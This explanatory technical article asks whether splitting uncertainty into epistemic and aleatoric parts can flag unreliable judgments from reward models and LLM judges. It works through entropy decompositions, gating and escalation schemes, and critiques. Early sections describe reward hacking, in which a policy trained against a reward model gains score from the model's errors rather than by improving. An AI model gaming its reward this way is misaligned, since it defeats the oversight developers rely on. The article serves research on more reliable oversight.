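# Can the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty be trusted to flag unreliable reward judgments?

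## What is a reward judgment, and what are the two kinds of uncertainty about it?

A reward judgment is a score for a language model's response or a choice between two responses. It comes from either a reward model or an LLM judge. A reward model learns to score responses from comparisons in which people or other AI systems picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then use its scores to train the language model further. An LLM judge is a capable language model prompted to compare or grade responses in words.

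Both sources make mistakes, and training magnifies them because the language model learns to produce whatever scores highly, even when the score is undeserved. A common safeguard is to estimate the uncertainty of each judgment and distrust judgments with high uncertainty. Many versions split the estimate into noise in the preferences (aleatoric uncertainty) and the scorer's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), and rely on the epistemic part to identify unreliable judgments.

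### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt x, a response that the annotator preferred, and a response that the annotator rejected. Most reward models turn such pairs into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the notation of *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ is

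p(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin is the difference between the two scores. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 4.6 gives 0.99. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average of −log σ(margin) over the data, where each margin is the preferred response's score minus the other's. This makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model.

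The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt changes no predicted preference. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that several reward models can therefore give one response very different scores and still agree about every comparison. The spread of their raw scores may reflect only an arbitrary offset, so the paper measures uncertainty about the pair instead. *RewardUQ* keeps separate scores for the two responses but adds a training term that pulls them towards zero.

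Developers then use the reward model to train the policy, the language model whose behaviour they want to improve. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The algorithm maximises the expected value of r(x, y) minus a penalty for the policy's divergence from a reference model. Human preferences affect this objective only through r, so the algorithm reinforces a response that r overrates as readily as one that deserves the same score.

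The result is reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward from the reward model's errors rather than from better responses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, describes it as exploiting omissions and artifacts in the measured objective without improving the intended outcome.

Reward models can get ordinary comparisons wrong. Xu and colleagues cite the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model detects small changes in content and isn't swayed by style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model of the time, chose correctly in 46.6% of cases there, which is worse than random guessing. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, used as an LLM judge, reached 78.9%. But a judge that writes out its reasoning takes many times longer than a reward model, and policy training requires a great many judgments, so it would be useful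 to find the few that need a second look.

### What a gate can do with a doubtful judgment

A gate is a rule that determines what happens to a judgment based on its uncertainty score. The simplest gate withholds a judgment when it is too uncertain. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) accept an LLM judge's verdict only when its confidence reaches a threshold. They set the threshold on a small sample of human preferences so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate the user has chosen. Withholding verdicts reduces coverage. With a target of 90% agreement on pairs of text summaries, their system returned a verdict on about 56% of the pairs.

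When a judge withholds a judgment, the case often goes to a more expensive judge. In the same work, pairs that Mistral-7B leaves undecided go to GPT-3.5, and those still undecided go to GPT-4. Xu and colleagues do this during policy training, passing cases from a fast reward model to a strong LLM judge. The last resort may be a person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects the judge to be weaker and cheaper than the system it oversees in many cases, so it treats the ability to ask for further guidance as one of the judge's key properties. That ability depends on calibrated uncertainty, meaning stated probabilities that match actual frequencies, and the paper warns that judges built from general-purpose language models do not have this by default.

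A gate can also keep the judgment but reduce its effect. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, propose discarding uncertain rewards or lowering them. A gate can instead prioritize doubtful pairs for annotation, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses the reward model's epistemic uncertainty to choose which preferences to collect.

These uses require different things of the uncertainty score. Withholding or discounting works well only if the score is high where the judgment is wrong. Escalation also requires the next judge to do better on the pairs that reach it. A label is worth buying if it changes the model, whether or not the current judgment is right. The same score may therefore work for one use and fail for another, and the literature often moves between these uses without saying so.

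### Noise and ignorance

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin. However many tosses a model has seen, its best possible forecast for the next one is still a 50% chance of heads. Epistemic uncertainty arises when a model has too little data to determine its parameters precisely, so different parameter settings fit the data equally well but give different answers.

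For preferences, the equivalent of the coin is a pair of responses that people disagree about. Lou and colleagues point out that tastes differ between people and that one person's choices shift with mood and context. More labels of the same kind would measure this disagreement more precisely but would not remove it. If a pair is hard only because the training data contained nothing like it, more labels should help. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, define the aleatoric part as irreducible "given the observation model", a qualification that will be important later.

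In an experiment from *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026), epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty behaved as their definitions require. Lail made up 500 three-sided dice with known biases and gave an LLM judge a description of each, ranging from no information to strong hints. The judge predicted how 100 rolls would fall, and a small statistical model combined the prediction with a few actual rolls. As more rolls were added, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, because rolling a die gives information about its bias. The aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892, because rolling a die doesn't make it any less random.

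### The entropy identity

The standard way to measure the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy. Let Y be the label of a pair, 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let θ be the parameters of the reward model. Training does not determine θ completely, so a Bayesian treatment keeps a probability distribution over its possible values, called the posterior. Each value of θ gives a prediction p(y|θ), and averaging these over the posterior gives the prediction p(y) that the system uses.

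The total uncertainty is the entropy of that averaged prediction, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). For a choice between two responses, it ranges from 0 bits when one outcome is certain to 1 bit when both are equally likely.

To split it, take a single value of θ and measure how far its prediction lies from the average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions:

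D(θ) = Σ p(y|θ) log₂ [p(y|θ) / p(y)] = −H(Y|θ) − Σ p(y|θ) log₂ p(y).

Now average both sides over θ. The first term on the right becomes −E[H(Y|θ)]. In the second term only p(y|θ) depends on θ, and its average is p(y), so the term becomes H(Y). The average divergence on the left is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, written I(Y;θ). Rearranging gives

H(Y) = E[H(Y|θ)] + I(Y;θ).

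The first part is the average entropy of the individual predictions. Each prediction is made with θ fixed, so its entropy doesn't come from uncertainty about θ and counts as aleatoric. The second part grows as the predictions disagree more, and it counts as epistemic.

Neither part can be negative, so neither can exceed the total. Smith and Gal note that mutual information must therefore be low when the averaged prediction is confident. A reward model whose averaged prediction is 0.99 has at most 0.08 bits of epistemic uncertainty, even if it has badly misjudged the pair.

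Nobody can average over every possible θ in a large network, so practitioners use an ensemble of M models and treat them as samples from the posterior. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the recipe:

- total uncertainty: average the M predictions, then take the entropy;
- aleatoric uncertainty: take the entropy of each prediction, then average the M entropies;
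- epistemic uncertainty: subtract the second number from the first.

They call this a rather coarse approximation. Training costs usually limit M to between five and ten, and Lou and colleagues use three members. The ensembles that *RewardUQ* compares reduce these costs differently, by training small heads or adapters on one shared language model.

### Where the measure came from

The formula began as a rule for choosing which inputs to label. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to find the input whose label would most reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. Computing that reduction directly requires entropies over a huge parameter space, recalculated for every candidate input and every possible label. They saw that the reduction is a mutual information, which is symmetric, so it can be computed from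 the entropies of the predicted labels instead. For a yes-or-no label, each of these entropies depends on a single probability.

Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) picks inputs where the prediction averaged over parameter settings is uncertain but the prediction from each setting is confident. The paper that introduced BALD also applies it to pairwise preferences, the setting of reward models, where the probability of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their hidden scores.

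Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, called the two terms aleatoric and epistemic. In one of their tests, the training points lay in three clusters and the noise varied with the input. The epistemic term rose in the gaps between the clusters, where new data would help most, but the total uncertainty did not identify the gaps. They also split the total variance into the sum of the variance of the individual mean predictions and the average of the individual variances. Smith and Gal later showed that the variance between the members' predicted probabilities is, up to a constant, the leading term of the mutual information, so the two versions often rise and fall together.

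Smith and Gal took a measure of how much a label would teach the model and used it to detect mistakes, rather than to choose which labels to buy. They wanted to detect adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier confidently wrong. Wimmer and colleagues note a related shift in how mutual information is used. Houlsby and colleagues used it to reduce uncertainty about the parameters, and later researchers interpret it as uncertainty about the outcome. The algebra permits both readings, but it doesn't settle whether an input whose label would teach the model a lot is also one the model is likely to get wrong.

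### Two members, worked in bits

Suppose an ensemble of two reward models judges one pair of responses, and both models give the first response a probability of 0.5. The average prediction is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the aleatoric part is 1 bit and the epistemic part is 0.

Suppose instead that one member predicts 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average is again 0.5, so the total is again 1 bit. But each prediction has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, so the aleatoric part is about 0.08 bits and the epistemic part is about 0.92 bits. The table adds two more cases for comparison.

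| First member | Second member | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The split distinguishes the first two rows, which total uncertainty alone cannot do, and the difference seems to matter for what to do next. If people divide evenly over a pair, a better judge cannot help, because either choice will please half of them. When the ensemble members give 0.99 and 0.01, at least one of them is badly wrong, and a judge that can identify which could replace an even split with a nearly certain verdict. Xu and colleagues therefore route pairs by epistemic uncertainty alone, since a strong judge may help there but may add little where the uncertainty is aleatoric. Their epistemic score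 comes from distance to the training data, not from an ensemble. Lou and colleagues treat high uncertainty of either kind as grounds for filtering.

Researchers mostly check such scores with two statistics. One is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, such as a wrong judgment above a right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Jung and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo state its confidence in its own verdicts on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat responses, and that confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55.

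Rank correlation measures how similarly two scores order the same items, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In Lail's dice experiment, the epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error and 0.08 with the true randomness of the dice, while the aleatoric estimate had −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the randomness. This is the desired pattern, since each estimate should track its own kind of uncertainty. However, the statistical model was given how informative each description was as an input, which reliably indicated where the judge was ignorant, and reward models seldom have such an indicator.

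### What a high number could mean

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) states that mutual information equals the expected regret of the averaged prediction, where regret is the extra logarithmic loss from using that prediction in place of the true probabilities. The expectation is taken over the model's own posterior, so the 0.92 bits in the second row of the table are the regret one should expect if the truth is either 0.99 or 0.01.

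Suppose neither member is right and people split evenly over the pair. The averaged prediction of 0.5 is then exactly right and has zero regret, yet the gate flags it. Now suppose that in the last row, where both members predict 0.99, 99% of people prefer the other response. The regret is about 6.5 bits, but the epistemic uncertainty is 0. The entropy identity allows both cases because every term in it comes from the members' predictions and none from people's actual preferences. Does high epistemic uncertainty then mean that the judgment is probably wrong, or only that the particular models chosen disagree about this pair?

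## Is the split a property of the data or of the chosen model?

The entropy identity divides total uncertainty exactly, but it applies to the predictions of a chosen model, and a different model can give a different split for the same labels. In preference data, the split depends on the assumed source of noise, the information missing from the input, and arbitrary offsets in the scores.

### One preference rate, two noise models

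Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. *RewardUQ* describes two statistical models that could produce this figure. In the more common one, which the paper adopts, each response has a fixed reward and only the label is random. An annotator chooses A with probability σ(margin), where the margin is A's reward minus B's, and a margin of 0.405 gives 60%. The reward has no aleatoric uncertainty in this model, so any uncertainty about it is epistemic.

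In the other model the reward varies too. At each comparison the two rewards come from normal distributions, and the label is a coin flip that depends on the difference between the rewards drawn. Averaging over this extra noise flattens the sigmoid. With no noise it keeps its usual shape, and with a great deal of noise it approaches 50% whatever the margin. A good approximation is

p ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) ),

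where m is the average margin and v is the variance of the noise on the difference. With m = 1 and v = 13 the square root is about 2.47, and the predicted preference is again about 60%.

| | Fixed reward | Gaussian reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 0.405 | 1 |
| Variance of the noise on the difference | 0 | 13 |
| Predicted preference for A | 60% | 60% |
| Entropy of the label (bits) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
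| Share of that entropy due to reward noise (bits) | 0 | 0.53 |
| Share left once the drawn rewards are known (bits) | 0.97 | 0.44 |

A label for this pair is only a yes or a no, and both models give yes the same probability. A million more labels would give a very precise estimate of the 60% but still favour neither model. Yet the reward's aleatoric variance is 13 in one column and zero in the other.

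Labels for other pairs are only a limited help in detecting reward noise. Suppose a response C trails B by as much as B trails A. If every response has the same amount of noise, the fixed-reward and noisy-reward models both predict that about 69% of people prefer A to C, because equal noise has almost the same effect as shrinking every reward by a constant factor. Unequal noise is easier to detect. If all of the variance belongs to B, 60% of people still prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, but 88% prefer A to C. Fixed rewards cannot produce that pattern, because each 60% preference implies a reward gap of 0.405, and the combined gap of 0.81 gives only 69%. A varied set of comparisons can therefore reveal reward noise if the rest of the model is right.

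Numerical ratings are more informative than yes-or-no choices. Lou and colleagues use the Gaussian model but train it on scores that annotators gave to separate attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. One can measure how widely such scores spread around the predicted value, so the variance their model outputs has a basis in the data that a variance fitted to yes-or-no choices may lack.

### Disagreement that a missing variable creates

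Suppose two equally large groups of annotators have opposite and perfectly stable preferences, so everyone in one group picks response A and everyone in the other picks B. If the data set doesn't record who belongs to which group, the best possible prediction is 50%, and the label has 1 bit of entropy that no further labels of the same kind will remove. Once the developers add a column for the group, the entropy falls to zero, even though the annotators and their choices are the same.

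Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects the annotation but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week, lapses of attention, or the instructions the annotator followed. They write the true utility of a response a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, while an ordinary reward model can learn only a function of a.

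They also prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This voting rule largely ignores how much people care. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of annotators lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is better by 1.2 units on average, but the reward model gives the response that omits it a 0.8 probability of being preferred. The aleatoric part is 0.72 bits and the epistemic part is zero, since the model has learned the 80% exactly. A gate that relies on epistemic uncertainty would pass this judgment. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that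 no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. The spread represents hidden context, not a shortage of data, and need not shrink even with infinitely many labels. They compute r², the share of the variation in utility that the visible features account for, and attribute the rest, 1 − r², to hidden context.

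They tested this on HH-RLHF, a data set of chatbot comparisons in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. A model that describes each distribution by its mean and variance had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined. Mixing the objectives without recording which one applied to each pair created spread, as the theory predicts.

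A second version of the method, which spreads probability over a fixed grid of utility values, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixing, ranking the combined data last. But on the same helpfulness labels, the first version attributes 11% of the variation to hidden context and the second attributes 37%. Changing the model here preserved the ordering of the data sets but changed the estimated amount of noise.

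The spread was still useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues took jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often a reward model preferred the harmful response to a safe one. A standard reward model trained on the combined data did so for 25.1% of the prompts. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of the grid model's distribution lowered the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Most definitions would class this spread as aleatoric, but it exposed important errors. It worked because the two objectives disagree specifically about harmful answers. If the groups instead preferred different writing styles, the same rule would penalise the styles they disagreed about.

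Recent gates still treat disagreement between annotators as noise. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) collects several reward annotations for each action, calls their spread aleatoric, and adjusts confidence using both this spread and the disagreement within an ensemble. It assumes that some function of the two uncertainties bounds the reward's error. In the Pell Grant case, that bound would have to come entirely from the aleatoric part.

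### Scores that differ without disagreeing

Score offsets can also look like uncertainty, even though they don't change any predicted preference. Suppose one member of an ensemble scores a pair of responses (3, 1) and another scores it (13, 11). Both give the first response a margin of 2 and predict that 88% of people prefer it. But the two members' scores for each response differ by 10, which gives a sample variance of 50.

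A gate based on single scores would treat this as severe doubt. Some methods that *RewardUQ* compares build an interval around each score from the standard deviation, which is 7.1 here, and then combine the intervals into bounds on the preference probability. With one standard deviation on each side and no correction for offsets, the bounds for this pair run from almost 0 to almost 1, although the members agree exactly.

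Comparing the two responses directly solves the problem. Each member's margin is 2, so the variance of the margin is zero. The variances of the two separate scores add up to 100, but the scores' covariance is 50, and subtracting twice that leaves zero. Xu and colleagues use a model that reads both responses and outputs the margin directly, because even infinite preference data would not determine the offset of separate scores.

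Centring the scores also works, because subtracting each member's average for the pair turns both sets into (1, −1). The training term in *RewardUQ* encourages centred scores by penalising the squared sum of the two scores. But it applies only to the training pairs, so members' scores may diverge again on unfamiliar prompts, where a gate is most needed.

The harm from these offsets depends on how the gate uses the variance. If the offset is the same for every response to a prompt, subtracting a penalty based on the variance lowers all of their scores equally and keeps their order, but a threshold on the variance would discard the whole prompt. Offsets can also hide real disagreement. If the members disagree about a response with a variance of 2, and independent offsets contribute another 50, the disagreement raises the standard deviation only from 7.07 to 7.21, compared with 0 to 1.41 without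 the offsets.

Some gates on raw scores avoid this fault. Lou and colleagues flag responses by the largest gap between any two members' scores, which would be 10 in the example above. But because their members learn from ratings on a common scale, which fixes the offset, a gap of 10 would be a real disagreement about the rating.

### What the two words are supposed to mean

Researchers have not agreed on a definition that would settle these cases. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a critique of the split as applied to language-model agents, lists seven schools of thought and shows that some contradict each other even in toy problems.

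One of their examples closely resembles the ensemble that gave 0.99 and 0.01. A learner has ruled out every possibility except that the answer is always yes or that it is always no. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of plausible models, it is close to zero, because only two are left. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on where that data lies. All three definitions have legitimate uses, but a gate would treat the 0.99 and 0.01 scores differently depending on which definition it used.

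Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem when the model is too simple. Suppose people like longer responses up to a point and dislike them beyond it, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. Its predictions will stay uncertain however many labels it receives. Some researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric because more data won't remove it within this model class, while others call it epistemic because a better model class would remove it.

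Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, ran an experiment on a yes-or-no problem whose true probabilities they knew. The boundary between the classes was curved. A model restricted to straight boundaries stayed more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, however much data they added. Neural networks with only one or two hidden units were also too uncertain, even with 20,000 training examples, but the excess vanished as the networks grew wider. Someone who had tried only adding data would have attributed this excess uncertainty to noise.

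The distinction is even harder to draw in conversation. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that when a request is unclear, a chatbot's uncertainty is irreducible given the words so far, but one follow-up question might remove it. They cite an older view from engineering, put forward by Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, that the two labels only indicate which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce. The same applies to an LLM judge that could ask what a response is for.

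Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, blame the confusion on using two words for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" has stood for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the entropy that would remain after infinite training. These can all differ. They propose to start from a decision and a loss function. Uncertainty is then the loss that the model itself expects from its best action, written h, and for the logarithmic loss h is the familiar entropy. The reducible part is

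h(now) − E[h(after unlimited new data)],

where the average runs over the data that a stated collection policy would produce. This is well defined once someone has specified the loss, the learning method and the policy. If the model class contains the truth and the policy covers all inputs, the choice of policy can drop out. Misspecification brings it back.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty can depend entirely on how the data is collected. In Young's example, labels for ordinary inputs are fair coin flips, while an unknown yes-or-no fact determines every label for rare inputs. The training data contains only ordinary inputs. The mutual information between the unknown fact and a rare input's label stays at 1 bit however much of this data is added, but a single label for a rare input would reduce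 it to zero. Mutual information, the standard measure, therefore classifies all of the uncertainty about that label as epistemic, while the textbook definition, which counts only uncertainty that vanishes with more training data, classifies none of it as epistemic. The problem persists when the training data includes a few rare inputs. If they make up one label in a thousand, about 0.6 bits remain on average after 500 labels.

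### A split relative to stated choices

Some researchers accept all of this and still keep the distinction. According to Alamri and colleagues, Yusuf Sale and co-authors (2026) defend the split as relative to a stated setup, so the same uncertainty can change category when the setup changes. They also argue that critics have found flaws only in particular formulas. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) had taken a similar position in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, using the example of a die roll, which is random to someone who sees only the die but predictable to someone who has measured every relevant physical quantity. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, also acknowledges that measuring additional features can reduce the aleatoric kind. Even Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the terms remain useful, especially for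 choosing which data to label, if authors say what they mean by them.

In physics, the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty does not depend entirely on the chosen model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates randomness that a richer model could explain from randomness that is part of a fundamental theory. Nobody has a comparable theory of human taste, so for preferences the split can only be defined relative to a chosen model.

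This reply suits a gate well because a gate has few possible actions. It can buy a label, consult a judge or withhold the verdict. Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman observe in their survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that has to decide at once. For a gate, "reducible" can mean that one of its actions would help.

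The reply only partly succeeds for the two noise models. Under either model, more labels for the same pair will not change a preference rate already known to be 60%, so the choice of model doesn't matter for a gate that buys labels. It does matter for a gate that discounts high-variance rewards, because that gate discounts the pair under one model but not the other. Declaring the model openly doesn't establish whether the variance of 13 describes the annotators. Developers need ratings or a suitable range of comparisons to establish that.

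The relative view is most useful for hidden context, because it suggests recording the group. It also shows that when Xu and colleagues expect an LLM judge to add little where uncertainty is aleatoric, they implicitly assume that the judge has only the information the reward model has. A judge whose instructions name the group, or say whether to grade for helpfulness or harmlessness, could settle a pair to which the reward model assigns roughly even odds. A router that escalates only epistemic cases would never send it that pair. However, if the policy won't have access to a user's group, recording the group can't determine which response it should give, though it may show that the policy should ask.

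Score offsets show that the usual reply, which fixes the model, the features and the obtainable preference data, is not enough to label uncertainty correctly. With those fixed, the variance of 50 is irreducible and therefore aleatoric, yet the ensemble reports it as epistemic. Both labels are wrong, because nobody doubts which response people prefer. The setup must also specify which quantity is uncertain. The approach of Bickford Smith and colleagues does this from the start, since a choice between two responses depends only on the margin between their scores, so the offset never enters the loss.

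Even a fully specified split does not measure whether the prediction is right. Alamri and colleagues add a separate term for this, the distance between the averaged prediction and the true probabilities, but nobody can calculate it from the model alone. In their experiment with only 200 training examples, widening the networks kept lowering the networks' uncertainty, even beyond an intermediate width, where it also moved the predictions further from the true probabilities.

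## Does mutual information measure what the model does not know?

Mutual information may be a poor measure of what a model does not know, even after a developer has fixed the model, the data and the uncertain quantity. Wimmer and colleagues check it against six properties they expect of any uncertainty measure. They object to the formula itself, so their objection would hold even if someone could average over every possible parameter setting exactly.

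For a given pair of responses, let p be the share of people who prefer response A. The model's belief about p is a distribution over the values from 0 to 1. An ensemble represents that distribution with a few points, one for each member's prediction.

### The six properties

In terms of this belief, the properties are:

- **A0:** Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative.
- **A1:** Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the belief puts all its weight on one value of p.
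- **A2:** Epistemic and total uncertainty are at their maximum when every value of p is equally likely.
- **A3:** Spreading the belief out around the same average never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty. A strict version requires both to rise.
- **A4:** Moving the whole belief towards p = 0.5, without changing its shape, never lowers aleatoric or total uncertainty.
- **A5:** Moving the whole belief without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

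Total uncertainty fails the strict version of A3 because it is the entropy of the average, which does not depend on the spread around that average. Wimmer and colleagues concede that one could defend this, since the label may be equally hard to predict whatever the spread. They also argue that mutual information fails A2, A3 and A5.

They are wrong about A3. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), which Wimmer co-wrote, proves that spreading out a belief around the same average cannot lower mutual information. The total uncertainty stays the same because it depends only on the average. The entropy curve bends downwards on both sides of its peak, so spreading out the values of p lowers their average entropy, which is the aleatoric part. Mutual information, the epistemic part, is the total minus the aleatoric part, so it rises.

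The original example moves from an even split between p = 0.45 and p = 0.95 to a uniform belief. This shifts the average from 0.70 to 0.50, so A3 doesn't apply, and mutual information rises anyway, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) repeats the mistake.

Mutual information does violate A5, but by less in the original example than the paper suggests. Wimmer and colleagues report 0.04 bits for a uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.08 bits for one between 0.45 and 0.85. Evaluating the integrals gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits.

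The same gap between ensemble members produces more epistemic uncertainty near the ends of the scale. A two-member ensemble that predicts 0.4 and 0.6 has 0.03 bits of epistemic uncertainty, while one that predicts 0.79 and 0.99 has 0.09 bits, although the gap is 0.2 in both. A gate that uses this score would therefore flag the second ensemble before the first, even though both members of the second choose A and the members of the first choose different responses.

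### Ignorance scores lower than a two-way split

The failure of A2 is the centre of the critique. Suppose the model has no idea how many people prefer A, and a uniform belief expresses this. The average of p is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The aleatoric part is the entropy averaged over all values of p:

∫₀¹ −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] dp = 1 / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits.

That leaves only 0.28 bits for the epistemic part, in a case where the model is supposed to know nothing.

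Now suppose that only two possibilities are left, as in the yes-or-no example from Kirchhof and colleagues. Either everyone prefers A or everyone prefers B, and both are equally likely.

| Belief about p | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1, with equal odds | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

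The second belief gets the highest possible epistemic score. A uniform belief scores lower because it includes many values close to its mean. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance.

Sale and colleagues, however, call A2 controversial. Wimmer and colleagues themselves doubt that a uniform distribution can represent ignorance, because the distribution is the same whether the model has no information about p or has learned that all preference rates are equally common among pairs like this one.

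There is also a practical argument against A2. Suppose a gate can pass the pair to a judge that knows p and picks the more popular response. Under the split belief, people are unanimous but the model does not know which response they prefer, so escalation raises the expected share of people who get their preferred response from 50% to 100%. Under the uniform belief, it raises that share from 50% to 75%, because the more popular response has 75% support on average. Escalation is therefore worth more under the split belief, and mutual information correctly ranks the two beliefs in that order.

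The order is less helpful for a gate that withholds verdicts. The chance of having picked the less popular response is 50% under both beliefs, but a mutual information threshold of 0.5 bits would withhold only the verdict based on the split belief.

### Ignorance inside the noise estimate

The estimate of 0.72 bits for aleatoric uncertainty is just as questionable. The real noise for a pair is the entropy at its true preference rate, which is fixed. The formula averages the entropy over the model's distribution of possible rates, so the estimate depends on the model's epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real noise.

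Suppose everyone prefers A, so the real noise is zero and every label is a vote for A. A model starts from the uniform belief and updates it by Bayes' rule as labels arrive.

| Labels seen, all for A | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

All of this uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more labels remove it. Yet the formula classes most of it as aleatoric at every stage, and after ten unanimous labels the aleatoric share is 88%. This happens even though the model's prior includes the true preference rate and its updating is exact. A router that escalates only epistemic cases would escalate almost nothing. If people were evenly divided, the aleatoric estimate would start at the same 0.72 bits and rise towards 1.

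Wimmer and colleagues attribute the problem to the requirement that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty add up to total uncertainty. Under an ideal measure, total and epistemic uncertainty would both be at their maximum at the start of learning. If the two share a scale, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, even when the labels are noisy. Entropy and mutual information avoid this contradiction only because mutual information starts low. They suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty could at best be a lower bound on the noise, rising towards the true value as the model learns.

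### What trained classifiers did

Wimmer and colleagues then looked for these problems in two kinds of trained classifier. The first was a deep ensemble of ten networks, each trained from a different random starting point. The second was a Laplace approximation, which trains a single network, fits a bell-shaped distribution around its parameters and draws ten sets of parameters from it. Both learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with ten classes in each dataset. The uncertainties below are on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the test images.

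| Classifier and data | Aleatoric, 1% of training data | Epistemic, 1% | Aleatoric, all training data | Epistemic, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, MNIST | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Laplace, MNIST | 0.009 | 0.766 | 0.022 | 0.072 |
| Ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 0.710 | 0.232 | 0.048 | 0.071 |
| Laplace, CIFAR-10 | 0.636 | 0.214 | 0.046 | 0.028 |

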